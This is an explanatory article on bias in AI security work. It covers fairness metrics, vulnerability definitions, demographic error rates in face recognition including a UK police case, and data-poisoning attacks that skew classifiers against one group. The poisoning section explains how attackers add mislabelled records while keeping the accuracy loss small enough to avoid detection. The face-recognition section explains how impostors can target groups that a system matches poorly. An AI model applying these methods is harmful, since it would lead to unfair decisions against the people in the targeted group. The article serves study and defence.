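# Bias and unfair outcomes in AI security and assurance work

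## What bias, vulnerability and assurance mean

Bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a systematic error or disparity in a system's outputs. It matters most when those outputs are used to sort people, as when lenders and employers rank applicants, hospitals flag patients and police forces match faces. Most of these systems are built with machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past examples instead of a programmer's instructions. Gaps and prejudices in the examples can carry over into the rules without anyone intending it.

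Computer security deals mainly with weaknesses that an adversary could use, an adversary being anyone who deliberately tries to make a system fail or misbehave. In AI, an attack and an unintended flaw can produce the same biased outcome. A loan model may turn down too many women because a saboteur fed it false records, or because its makers had poor data on women. Whether a security team should handle both cases depends a good deal on definitions, starting with "bias", which has at least three meanings in professional use.

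### Three senses of bias

In statistics, bias is error that consistently goes in one direction. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes it from random error, which can distort any single result but balances out over many. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning is biased, while one that unpredictably reads two kilos too high or too low has random error. Similarly, a model that overstates every applicant's risk of default by five percentage points is biased, even though it makes the same error for everybody.

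Group bias is a disparity between groups of people, such as men and women. It can exist even when the average error that statisticians measure is zero. Suppose the model overstates women's risk by five points and understates men's by five. If there are as many women as men among the applicants, the errors cancel out, but every woman is rated ten points riskier than an equally reliable man.

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, and Schwartz and colleagues explain both terms for developers. Disparate treatment means that a person fares worse than others in a similar position because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a rule that appears neutral falls disproportionately on one group. They also warn that comparing groups can miss harm to people with disabilities. A timed test might shut out one candidate because of a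 particular impairment even if disabled candidates as a group score as well as everyone else.

Political bias is a systematic lean towards a party, a government or an ideology. A chatbot has a political bias if it readily lists one party's failures but changes the subject when someone asks about the other's. It may give the same slanted answer to every user regardless of race or sex, so it can do well on every comparison between groups of people and still be politically biased. Testing for political bias means comparing answers across topics and viewpoints, but many political questions have no agreed correct answer to measure against.

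An unfair outcome is a result that disadvantages people because of their group, whatever caused it. A measured disparity is evidence of an unfair outcome, and the strength of that evidence depends on the measure.

### Measuring a disparity between groups

Two measures recur in work on group bias. Both appear in Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, a study of deliberate attacks on fairness. The statistical parity difference (SPD) is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes:

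SPD = | approval rate of A − approval rate of B |

The equalized odds difference (EOD) takes account of who deserved approval. It uses the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of qualified people whom the system approves, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of unqualified people whom it approves. The EOD is whichever gap is larger:

EOD = max( | TPR of A − TPR of B | , | FPR of A − FPR of B | )

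A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Half the applicants in each group are qualified, meaning they would repay a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants approved | 450 of 500 (90%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Unqualified applicants approved | 100 of 500 (20%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| All applicants approved | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

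The SPD is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15. The gap in true positive rates is 0.20 and the gap in false positive rates is 0.10, so the EOD is 0.20. Some regulators prefer a ratio to a difference. The ratio here is 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73, which would fall short of the four-fifths rule of thumb in US employment guidelines. SPD and EOD both run from 0 to 1, and Chan and Tong prove that both reach 1 when a model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, provided each group contains both qualified and unqualified people.

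The EOD keeps only the larger gap and omits its direction. In the lender's case, group B meets a stricter standard throughout. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives a different example, in which the two groups have true positive rates of 0.7 and 0.4 and false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4. The second group's qualified members do worse than the first group's, but its unqualified members do better. The model looks as if it can hardly tell the second group's qualified and unqualified members apart, rather than as if it is stricter with that group. The EOD of 0.30 does not show this pattern.

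*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds because equal approval rates can hide bad treatment. Suppose the lender approves 400 people from each group. It picks only qualified applicants from group A, but picks at random from group B and ends up with 200 qualified and 200 unqualified. Although the SPD is zero, a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of approval in group A and a 40% chance in group B, and the EOD is 0.40.

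The SPD can also be nonzero when the EOD is zero. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, a lender with perfect foresight would produce an SPD of 0.20 and an EOD of zero. Hardt and colleagues think such a predictor can hardly count as discriminatory, since it tracks what people do. Their argument is persuasive, but they take the repayment gap as given. Schwartz and colleagues use the term systemic bias for institutional practices that favour some social groups over others, and anyone who traces the repayment gap to such practices will not find an EOD of zero very reassuring. The EOD is also hard to measure in practice, because it requires knowing who was qualified, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

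Hardt and colleagues identify another limit that matters for security. Measures of this kind depend only on the decisions, the true outcomes and the group labels. They call such measures "oblivious" and show that situations requiring different judgements about fairness can yield identical figures. An EOD of 0.20 could therefore result from thin data, a careless design or sabotage, and the figure alone cannot show which.

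### Vulnerabilities and threat models

Security specialists describe damage in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information. Integrity means that data and outputs stay correct and free of unauthorised changes. Availability means that the system works when people need it. An outsider could break confidentiality by querying the loan model to reconstruct applicants' incomes, integrity by slipping false records into its training data, and availability by crashing it.

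In a presentation, Vassilev, a co-author of the NIST report on bias, describes an integrity violation in attacks on machine learning as causing incorrect model output. This is an attacker's objective, so the description excludes errors that the model makes without being attacked. Bias and security look hardest to tell apart here because a biased output is often an incorrect one.

The most widely used definition of a vulnerability comes from the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) programme, a public catalogue that gives each known weakness in a product a shared reference number. Software makers, research groups and national response teams assign the numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. More loosely,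 the definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Conditions with no security impact should not count. Examples of impact include greater access for an attacker, reduced availability of the target, or some other breach of security policy. Organisations that assign numbers may not accept or refuse a case solely because the product uses AI.

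The invented lender's unequal approval rates give no attacker any access and put nothing out of service, so on an ordinary reading they are not a vulnerability, however unfair they are. If the rates were unequal because outsiders could write to the lender's training data through an unprotected upload page, the page could qualify for a CVE number, and the disparity would be the harm that resulted from exploiting it.

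Other definitions would classify the cases differently. The *Vulnerabilities* page of the US National Vulnerability Database keeps an older CVE definition, which describes a vulnerability as a weakness in "computational logic" and gives code as the example. That fits a programming mistake better than behaviour a model has learned from data. NIST's online glossary, which collects definitions from many documents, includes one that counts any software error causing unintended behaviour as a vulnerability and doesn't mention exploitation. A biased loan model would arguably meet that definition. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) treats the stricter definition as the accepted one, notes that many serious reports of bias may not fit it, and proposes the broader term "flaw" for unexpected model behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope.

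Before looking for vulnerabilities, a security team usually writes a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what access they have, how they would do it and what the effect would be. The lender's threat model might include a contractor who enters repayment records, has permission to edit them, and relabels reliable borrowers from one district as defaulters, causing the next version of the model to refuse borrowers from that district. From this entry, the team can identify defences such as logging every edit or having a second person check a sample.

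For an AI system, such a statement can follow the NIST (2025) classification of attacks, which covers the type of system, the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge of how the model learns. The stage matters because it limits what an attacker can do. During training, an attacker may control some of the data, the labels, the model's internal parameters or the learning code. After release, many attackers can only send inputs and observe the outputs.

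All of those headings presuppose an attacker or an attack, so NIST leaves out failures that arise without adversarial use, and gives inaccuracy as an example. That is reasonable in a document about attacks, but a team that used the same headings as its complete list of risks would have nowhere to record that the model performs badly for group B.

### What red teams, audits and assurance produce

Red teamers search for failures by acting as attackers or, in AI work, also as ordinary users. They report each failure as a demonstration, which includes the input, the output it produced, and enough detail for someone else to repeat the result. With the loan model, this might be a pair of applications identical except for the first name, where the model approved one and refused the other. A demonstration proves that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. If a red team finds no failures,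 there may still be some that different people, or the same people with more time, would have found.

That limitation is worse for bias than for a conventional software bug. Cattell and colleagues observe that users expect a learned model to make mistakes. One misfiled email is almost no evidence that a spam filter is faulty, so investigators have to assess errors together, on a fair sample, before they can call them a problem. Cattell and colleagues do allow that some outputs are so bad that a single instance is enough.

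An audit is an examination of a system against a stated criterion, ideally by someone independent of its maker. It produces a finding backed by measurements. If the criterion were that the EOD must not exceed 0.10, an auditor of the invented lender could calculate an EOD of 0.20 from all 2,000 decisions and fail the system. This shows how often the problem occurs, which red teaming does not, at least for the groups in the sample. Cattell and colleagues illustrate this limit with a hypothetical model that an independent auditor has verified as free of demographic bias and that later turns out to be biased against a group the auditor never examined. An audit may also miss a rare input that triggers disastrous behaviour, because a random sample will probably not contain it, whereas red teamers search for such inputs deliberately.

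Assurance is the wider work of producing evidence that a system meets stated requirements. It includes testing, audits and certification, and lets a customer or regulator rely on the evidence without repeating the work. Schwartz and colleagues state that zero risk of bias is impossible in an AI system, so somebody has to choose a tolerable level and defend the choice. Security assurance for AI is also limited. Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a scheme is secure under given conditions, but NIST points out that no proofs of comparable strength exist for widely used learning algorithms, and that many defences against attacks on them have little evidence beyond having worked in practice.

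### Who intended the failure, and whom does it harm?

A disparity can have several causes, and a single cause can count as a vulnerability under some definitions but not others, so the labels are a poor guide to what a case involves. It is more useful to ask whether someone intended the failure and whether it harms the system's owner, its users or third parties.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, a database of more than 1,700 risks drawn from 74 existing frameworks, provides a precedent for handling the question of intent. It classifies causes as intentional, unintentional or unspecified, and classifies subject matter separately, with discrimination in one domain and the security of AI systems in another. This separation is sensible because discrimination has both intentional and unintentional causes.

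Bias can arise without an adversary or any intent to harm. The lender that chose well in group A and at random in group B illustrates a pattern that, according to Hardt and colleagues, appears naturally when a developer has little or no training data from one group. Schwartz and colleagues write that bias can do harm "regardless of intent", through unrepresentative samples, institutions whose staff merely follow existing rules, and mental shortcuts that people do not notice themselves taking.

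An attacker can also introduce bias deliberately. Chan and Tong study data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training records so that the model trained on them misbehaves. In their attack, the added records have labels that associate one group with good outcomes and the other with bad ones, and the attacker tries to keep overall accuracy roughly unchanged. A lender that monitors accuracy but never compares groups may not notice the bias.

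In both examples, refused applicants lose the most. They are third parties who neither own nor operate the model and may not know it exists. After the poisoning attack, the lender is also a victim, because it turns away good customers and has lost control of its own product. This difference between the examples affects who pays for a remedy, because an owner has an obvious commercial reason to guard against its own losses but a weaker one to look for harm that falls entirely on strangers, unless a law or scandal gives it a stronger reason.

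Intentional bias does not always involve an adversary, either. A lender might tell its developers to exclude a certain neighbourhood, or a company might tune its chatbot to flatter a government. The system's owner wants the unfair or slanted result in these cases, so a threat model that lists only the owner's enemies will not include it.

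## Face recognition: when unequal error rates weaken security

The invented lender needed security to protect its model from outsiders, but a face recognition model is often part of the security itself, because it unlocks phones, opens border gates and lets staff into buildings. If the model mistakes one person for another more often within one group than within others, people in that group get weaker protection, and so do the owners of buildings that rely on it. Group bias in such a system is therefore partly a security problem, even when nobody has tampered with the system.

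### Thresholds and errors

Unlocking a phone is one-to-one verification, in which the system compares a new photo with a stored one and decides whether they show the same person. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a NIST study (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), describes the usual method. A neural network turns each photo into a list of numbers that relate to identity, and the software compares the two lists to produce a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and any score at or above it counts as a match.

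The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between photos of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold for accepting a match lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

Most operators apply a single threshold to everybody, which can create a disparity. If strangers from one group tend to get higher similarity scores than strangers from another, more of their scores will exceed the threshold.

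One-to-many search compares a photo of an unknown person, the probe, with every photo in a database, the gallery. Some operators ask for a fixed number of the closest candidates, others only for candidates above a threshold. With a threshold, a bigger gallery usually means more errors, since every extra photo is another chance of a false match. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides, gives the standard formula for the chance that a search for somebody who is absent from a gallery of N people still returns a candidate:

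false positive rate of a search = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N ≈ N × false match rate

The chance that an innocent person matches somebody on a watchlist is roughly the false match rate multiplied by the length of the list, as long as that product is small. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, using a system with a false match rate of one in a million. One innocent visitor in 2,000 will match somebody on the list, which comes to five a day if 10,000 people visit each day.

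In another of Grother's examples, the gallery contains two groups, and nobody in one group matches anybody in the other. One group has 20,000 people and a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, while the other has 80,000 people and a rate of 1 in 10 million. A thousand searches for each group yield about 200 false positives in the smaller group and 8 in the larger, so a fifth of the gallery accounts for 96% of the false positives. This calculation doesn't apply to some search algorithms, because their false positive rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows.

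### Impostors and innocent suspects

In verification, a false match lets an impostor in. Suppose a bank lets customers log in with their faces. At its chosen threshold the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 when both people belong to group A and 1 in 500 when both belong to group B. Impostors from each group make 1,000 attempts on accounts held by members of their own group:

- Group A: 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 expected successes
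- Group B: 1,000 × 1/500 = 2 expected successes

If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is about 10% for group A and 86% for group B. The bank might not notice the problem in its statistics. If nine customers in ten belong to group A, the average rate across all customers is about 1 in 3,400. The gap between the two groups' rates adds only 0.0019 to an equalized odds calculation, even though group B's rate is twenty times group A's.

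An attacker can exploit unequal error rates without tampering with the model. The attacker only needs to know, or guess, whose accounts the system protects badly, and to find an impostor who resembles the victim. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairing impostors with targets of the same age, sex and race produced false positive rates about a hundred times higher than random pairing. A vendor's test results might therefore understate the risk if they rely on random pairing, since a real impostor is unlikely to choose a target at random.

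Every face recognition system has some false matches, and the bank accepted a certain rate when it set the threshold. If the bank's policy was 1 in 10,000 for everyone, group B's rate starts to look like a vulnerability in the CVE programme's sense of a violated security policy. How much this matters depends on how often impostors try. Grother and colleagues point out that impostors almost never try in some access systems, so the only relevant error there is turning away legitimate users. At group B's rate, a small office with one impostor attempt a year would have a false match once every 500 years on average. The rate matters more for a banking app that strangers can attack from anywhere.

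In a police search, a false match puts an innocent person under suspicion rather than letting an impostor in. That person is usually someone whose photo the police already hold from an earlier arrest. Police waste time and may lose track of the real suspect, but the person they wrongly pursue suffers the worst harm. Grother lists the arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey as incorrect.

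Misses can be security failures too. A person applying for a second passport under a false name wants the search to find no match, so this kind of fraud would be easier for members of a group with a high miss rate. A claim that a system is "less accurate" for some group therefore means little unless the reader knows which error it refers to and what the system is for.

### NIST's demographic tests

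For the 2019 study, Grother and colleagues ran 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms, mostly commercial, from 99 developers. The photos came from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the others, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

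False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. With the good-quality application photos, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. False positive rates were two to five times higher for women than for men, and were also higher for the very young and the old. Several algorithms from Chinese developers reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data was part of the cause, although the study did not test for causes.

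False negatives followed a different pattern. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate of missed matches but an elevated rate of false matches. This combination is a problem for security because a bank customer affected by it would have no reason to complain. The app recognises her every time, and she has no way of knowing that it is also unusually likely to mistake someone else for her.

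NIST still tests face recognition algorithms for differences in error rates between demographic groups. Its *FRTE Demographics* page, with a results table from March 2025, covers 50 groups, formed by combining five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. NIST compares people only with others of the same region, age band and sex, at a threshold that gives each algorithm an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. It attributes false non-matches largely to photography, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people. False matches occur even with flawless photos and can arise when the training data includes too few people from a group, so better cameras will do little to reduce them.

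Grother's June 2026 slides include results at that threshold for a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics. The false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. On average, a thousand impostor attempts would succeed 0.06 times against the Polish men and 14 times against the Nigerian women, a far wider gap than in the example of the invented bank. These are extremes from a single product. The 2019 study deliberately avoided averaging across algorithms because an operator typically uses only one and needs to know how it behaves.

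### The UK police search

British police use a Cognitec algorithm to search the Police National Database, which pools records from forces across the country. They run around 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photos, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports an independent test of the algorithm.

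The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras, and some from the police cadets. It searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 photos, balanced by sex and across Asian, Black and white people. The volunteer was in the gallery in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513.

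The table gives the results at five thresholds. "Right person found" is the share of searches that returned the volunteer when the volunteer was present. The other columns give the share that returned somebody when the volunteer was absent.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
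| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 0.8, Black men had a false positive rate of 0.4%, so the problem behind the figure for Black people as a whole falls almost entirely on women. The exact multiples are uncertain because only 60 of the volunteers were Black women and the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself. Even so, the differences between white people and the other two groups, and between Black women and Black men, were statistically significant.

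At a threshold of 0.9, the false positives disappear, but the algorithm misses people in some groups more often than others. It found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the gallery, 91.3% of the white ones and 86.9% of the Black ones. A missed match benefits a suspect, but it can harm a victim of crime or the family of a missing person whom police are trying to identify.

The demographics of wrong candidates also depend on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.7, assuming that the people searched for had the same demographics as people arrested. Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked wrong candidates, although they account for only about 1% of the arrests it used. White men would still be the largest group of wrong candidates, at 29%, but they account for 69% of the arrests. The laboratory notes that the choice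 of probes can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before publication. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, uses internal documents to show that the National Police Chiefs' Council learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision a month later.

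It is hard to tell how much the police lost, because the 56% and 14% figures do not separate good leads from bad. In the laboratory's test, moving from 0.8 to 0.9 eliminated about seven correct matches in every hundred, so many of the lost leads may have been wrong. But the volunteers' photos were mostly clear, and a blurred still from a security camera can get a low score against the right person.

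The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office summary gives the algorithm a success rate of over 99% at the operational setting, which suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, based on the laboratory's results. The real gallery is roughly a hundred times the size of the test gallery, which could raise false positives further. The summary describes wrong results for some groups as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances", which seems to understate the problem if one in ten searches for a Black woman who is not in the gallery returns someone else.

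The government's main defence is human review. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at each potential match and treat it as intelligence to check, never as evidence. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, though nobody knows how many people police questioned by mistake. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee local forces, also knew of no individual harm, but said this was "more by luck than design", according to DIGIT. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

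After the test, the Home Office bought a new algorithm, police reissued their guidance, and ministers asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, some acted without enough corroboration, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The government's defence rests on staff catching the software's errors, so these findings weaken it considerably. Earlier that month, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) had announced new safeguards and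 an independent watchdog.

### Better algorithms and higher thresholds

Large gaps in error rates are avoidable. In 2019 Grother and colleagues detected no difference in false positives between groups for several of the search algorithms they tested, including one from Idemia and one from NEC. The NEC algorithm was by many measures the most accurate they had evaluated. The Home Office's second *Summary* (2025) covers an Idemia algorithm intended for a new national matching service. An operator with a badly biased product can therefore often buy a better one, and the claim that all face recognition is biased is a poor reason to keep it.

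High overall accuracy does not guarantee equal error rates. In slides, Grother asks whether the most accurate algorithm is unbiased and presents results for a 2020 algorithm from the Chinese firm CloudWalk. At one fixed threshold, the CloudWalk algorithm's false match rate ranges from about 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 150, depending on who is compared with whom.

Official assurances about replacement algorithms also need careful reading. The Home Office says its new algorithm can run at settings with "no significant demographic variation". In the Cognitec test, the false positive rate at a setting of 0.85 was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people, yet the differences were too small for the laboratory to assess as statistically significant. A test with a few hundred volunteers can easily miss a real gap.

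Operators can also raise the threshold, but this loses some correct matches, and how much that matters depends on the use. In the Cognitec test, going from 0.8 to 0.85 cut false positives from 2.7% to 0.2% and lost 1.6 percentage points of correct matches, which seems worthwhile, at least with clear photos. A legitimate user rejected at a door or on a phone can usually try again, but a detective with a single blurred image cannot. Police therefore have a stronger argument for a low threshold than a bank does, provided that officers actually check the results.

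Setting a stricter threshold for group B alone would close the gap in false matches, but it would also lock out more of group B's genuine customers. Grother and colleagues considered thresholds tailored to individual users and advised against them.

### Has an attacker exploited such a gap?

Grother describes several ways to attack face recognition. An impostor can hold up a photo of the victim or use a hacked camera to feed false images into the system. Two people can also blend their faces into a single passport photo, called a morph, so that both can travel on that passport. None of these attacks depends on a difference in error rates between groups. The slides, the 2019 study and the UK test record no case of anyone choosing victims because a system was bad at telling members of their group apart.

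This is weak evidence that it has never happened. A successful impostor looks like an ordinary login, and a bank that does not record its customers' ethnicity could not see a pattern in the fraud. But attackers may have better options. Grother notes that anyone can easily copy a face from social media, and an impostor with a convincing copy of the victim's face does not need to rely on a 1 in 500 chance. Unequal error rates might make some other attacks easier, since a morph has to score well against two people at once, but the slides give no figures by group.

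Security teams routinely fix weaknesses before anyone is known to have exploited them, and this weakness is fairly easy to measure. Grother advises operators to find out which people the system confuses with each other, raise the threshold where necessary, and avoid algorithms whose false positive rates vary between groups.

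## Poisoned training data: attacks that make a model unfair

In data poisoning, unlike in the face recognition cases, someone tampers with the training records, and the whole purpose can be to harm a particular group. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) suggest two motives in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*. An adversary might want a government agency's model to look unfair so that it loses credibility, or might profit from skewed credit decisions. In this section, bias means group bias, except in one study of slanted answers.

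### What the attacker controls

Chan and Tong's attacker can read the training data and add records to it, but doesn't change or delete existing ones. The attacker's budget is the number of added records as a fraction of the original number, from zero to one. With a budget of 0.1 and a file of 5,000 loans, the attacker adds 500 false records.

Other papers assume attackers with different powers. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) compares an attacker who knows the training data and the model with one who has only similar data and must develop the attack on a substitute model. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) studies a much stronger attacker. Each training record has a fixed chance, below one half, of coming under this attacker's control. The attacker can replace those records with anything, and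 knows the remaining data and the learning method. Few real attackers could know that much, but a defence that held against this one would also hold against weaker ones.

The attacker might be an insider, like the contractor in the invented lender's threat model, or an outsider who contributes data. Solans and colleagues give the example of an online survey in which a minority of respondents answer maliciously.

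### Why overall accuracy hides the damage

Chan and Tong point out that a developer may not deploy a new model after finding that it performs worse than the old one. The attacker therefore wants to harm one group a lot while lowering overall accuracy only a little, which is easiest when the group is small.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 1,000 of them from group B, and half of each group is qualified, meaning they would repay. The original model approves 90% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups, so it is right 85% of the time. After the poisoning, it treats group A as before but approves only half of group B's qualified applicants and none of its unqualified ones. It wrongly refuses 200 more qualified applicants and correctly refuses 100 more unqualified ones. Overall accuracy falls from 85% to 84%, which a developer could easily attribute to chance.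 The statistical parity difference rises from zero to 0.30, and the equalized odds difference (EOD) from zero to 0.40.

Poisoning can make a model unfair without reducing its accuracy. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that in some situations the attacker they study can make any learning method produce a model with the best achievable accuracy and a large disparity, however much training data there is. The excess disparity the attacker can force is inversely proportional to the smaller group's share of the data, so halving that share doubles the excess.

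A comparison between groups would expose the invented attack, but only if the developer has group labels, compares the right groups, and uses test data that the attacker could not touch. Developers can easily overlook the last condition. Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, attacked models trained with an explicit limit on disparity. Such a limit offers less protection than it seems to, because the developer enforces it on poisoned training data. The experiments used COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, that researchers use to predict reoffending. With the limit at 0.1, one attack raised the disparity from 0.103 to 0.200, while accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.6%.

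### The naive Bayes theorem

Chan and Tong prove that poisoning can make one type of model as unfair as possible. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats each fact about a person as a separate piece of evidence. For every applicant it gives each possible outcome a score:

score of an outcome = (share of past records with that outcome) × (share of those records from the applicant's group) × (matching shares for income, employment and every other feature)

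The model predicts whichever outcome scores higher. It is called "naive" because it assumes the features are independent of one another once the outcome is known.

The attacker gives every added record from group A a favourable label and every added record from group B an unfavourable one. The theorem also requires that the other features become unrelated to the label as the number of added records grows, and that the final dataset contain equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable records. Under these conditions, enough added records will make the classifier predict from group membership alone, so both disparity measures reach 1.

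For the proof, take an applicant from group A and divide the favourable score by the unfavourable one. The result is a product of three ratios:

- **Outcomes.** The dataset contains as many favourable records as unfavourable ones, so this ratio is 1.
- **Group.** As the added records accumulate, group A's share of the favourable records approaches 100% and its share of the unfavourable ones approaches zero. This ratio grows without limit.
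- **Other features.** The added records swamp the genuine ones, so that any given income or job becomes about equally common under both outcomes. This ratio approaches 1.

The product eventually exceeds 1 for every applicant in group A and falls below 1 for every applicant in group B, whatever their income or job.

The word "eventually" matters because the proof assumes the attacker can add any number of records. In a file of 1,000 records split evenly between the two groups and the two outcomes, the group ratio starts at 1. Adding 50 records raises it to 1.1, hardly enough to outweigh a good income. Adding 1,000 raises it to 3, and reaching 100 would take 49,500 added records, about fifty times the original file.

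The theorem also covers only models that receive group membership as an input. It does not apply to a lender's model that leaves this out, although a feature such as postcode may act as a substitute. Evidence for other kinds of model, and for realistic attack budgets, has to come from experiments.

### What the experiments found

Chan and Tong tested a more efficient version of the attack on three public datasets: 800 German credit records, 1,500 records about drug use and 5,771 COMPAS records. They grouped people by gender in all three. Besides naive Bayes, they attacked logistic regression (which adds up weighted features), decision trees (which apply a series of tests) and nearest neighbours (which copies the outcomes of similar past cases). The table gives the change in accuracy and in EOD when there were as many false records as genuine ones.

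| Model | German: accuracy | German: EOD | Drug: accuracy | Drug: EOD | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −0.410 | +0.453 | −0.405 | +0.825 | −0.419 | +0.775 |
| Logistic regression | −0.235 | +0.828 | −0.244 | +0.834 | −0.281 | +0.770 |
| Decision tree | −0.215 | +0.765 | −0.205 | +0.729 | −0.306 | +0.775 |
| Nearest neighbours | −0.185 | +0.324 | −0.249 | +0.749 | −0.044 | +0.159 |

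The EOD reached its maximum of 1 in four of the twelve combinations, but the attack would be hard to miss, because half the records in the final dataset are false and eleven of the twelve models lost at least 18 percentage points of accuracy. The exception, nearest neighbours on COMPAS, lost only 4 points and also showed the smallest rise in disparity. Chan and Tong's abstract, by contrast, describes a small fraction of added records and an effect on accuracy only slightly worse than that of earlier attacks. An attacker could use a smaller budget or tune the method to protect accuracy, and Chan and Tong report that at most budgets it still raises disparity more than the attacks they compared it with.

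An extremely unfair model will be easy to notice because it will often be wrong, unless group and outcome nearly coincide in real life. By Chan and Tong's counts, a model that decided purely by gender would be right about 51% of the time on the COMPAS records and 61.5% on the German ones. A careful attacker would therefore stop well short of the extreme described in the theorem.

Earlier attacks were weaker but in some respects stealthier. Solans and colleagues tested their attack on 2,000 synthetic records and 6,167 from COMPAS, and it increased disparities with a modest loss of accuracy. When the attacker had limited knowledge, results became erratic once poisoned data exceeded about 20%, and accuracy then dropped enough to reveal the attack. The attack had less effect on decision trees, which Chan and Tong's attack can skew badly.

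Mehrabi and colleagues used the same three datasets as Chan and Tong and developed two families of attack. The "anchoring" attacks place false records close to genuine ones, and the "influence" attack directly optimises for unfairness. The influence attack reduced fairness more than any other attack they tried, including their reconstruction of the method by Solans and colleagues. Chan and Tong compare their attack only with the anchoring family, so their results don't show whether it beats the strongest earlier attack. Against logistic regression on COMPAS, Chan and Tong's attack raised the EOD by 0.770 and cut accuracy by 28 points, while an anchoring attack raised the EOD by 0.665 and cut accuracy by only 13 points, so many attackers would prefer the anchoring attack.

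Both 2020 studies also tried an attack aimed only at accuracy, and it had much less effect on fairness. An attacker who wants to make a model less accurate will not necessarily make it discriminate.

All of these datasets are small tables. An attacker with the budget in the table above would have to add a million false records to a bank's file of a million loan records, and the bank would presumably notice that the file had doubled in size.

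### Who could reach the training data?

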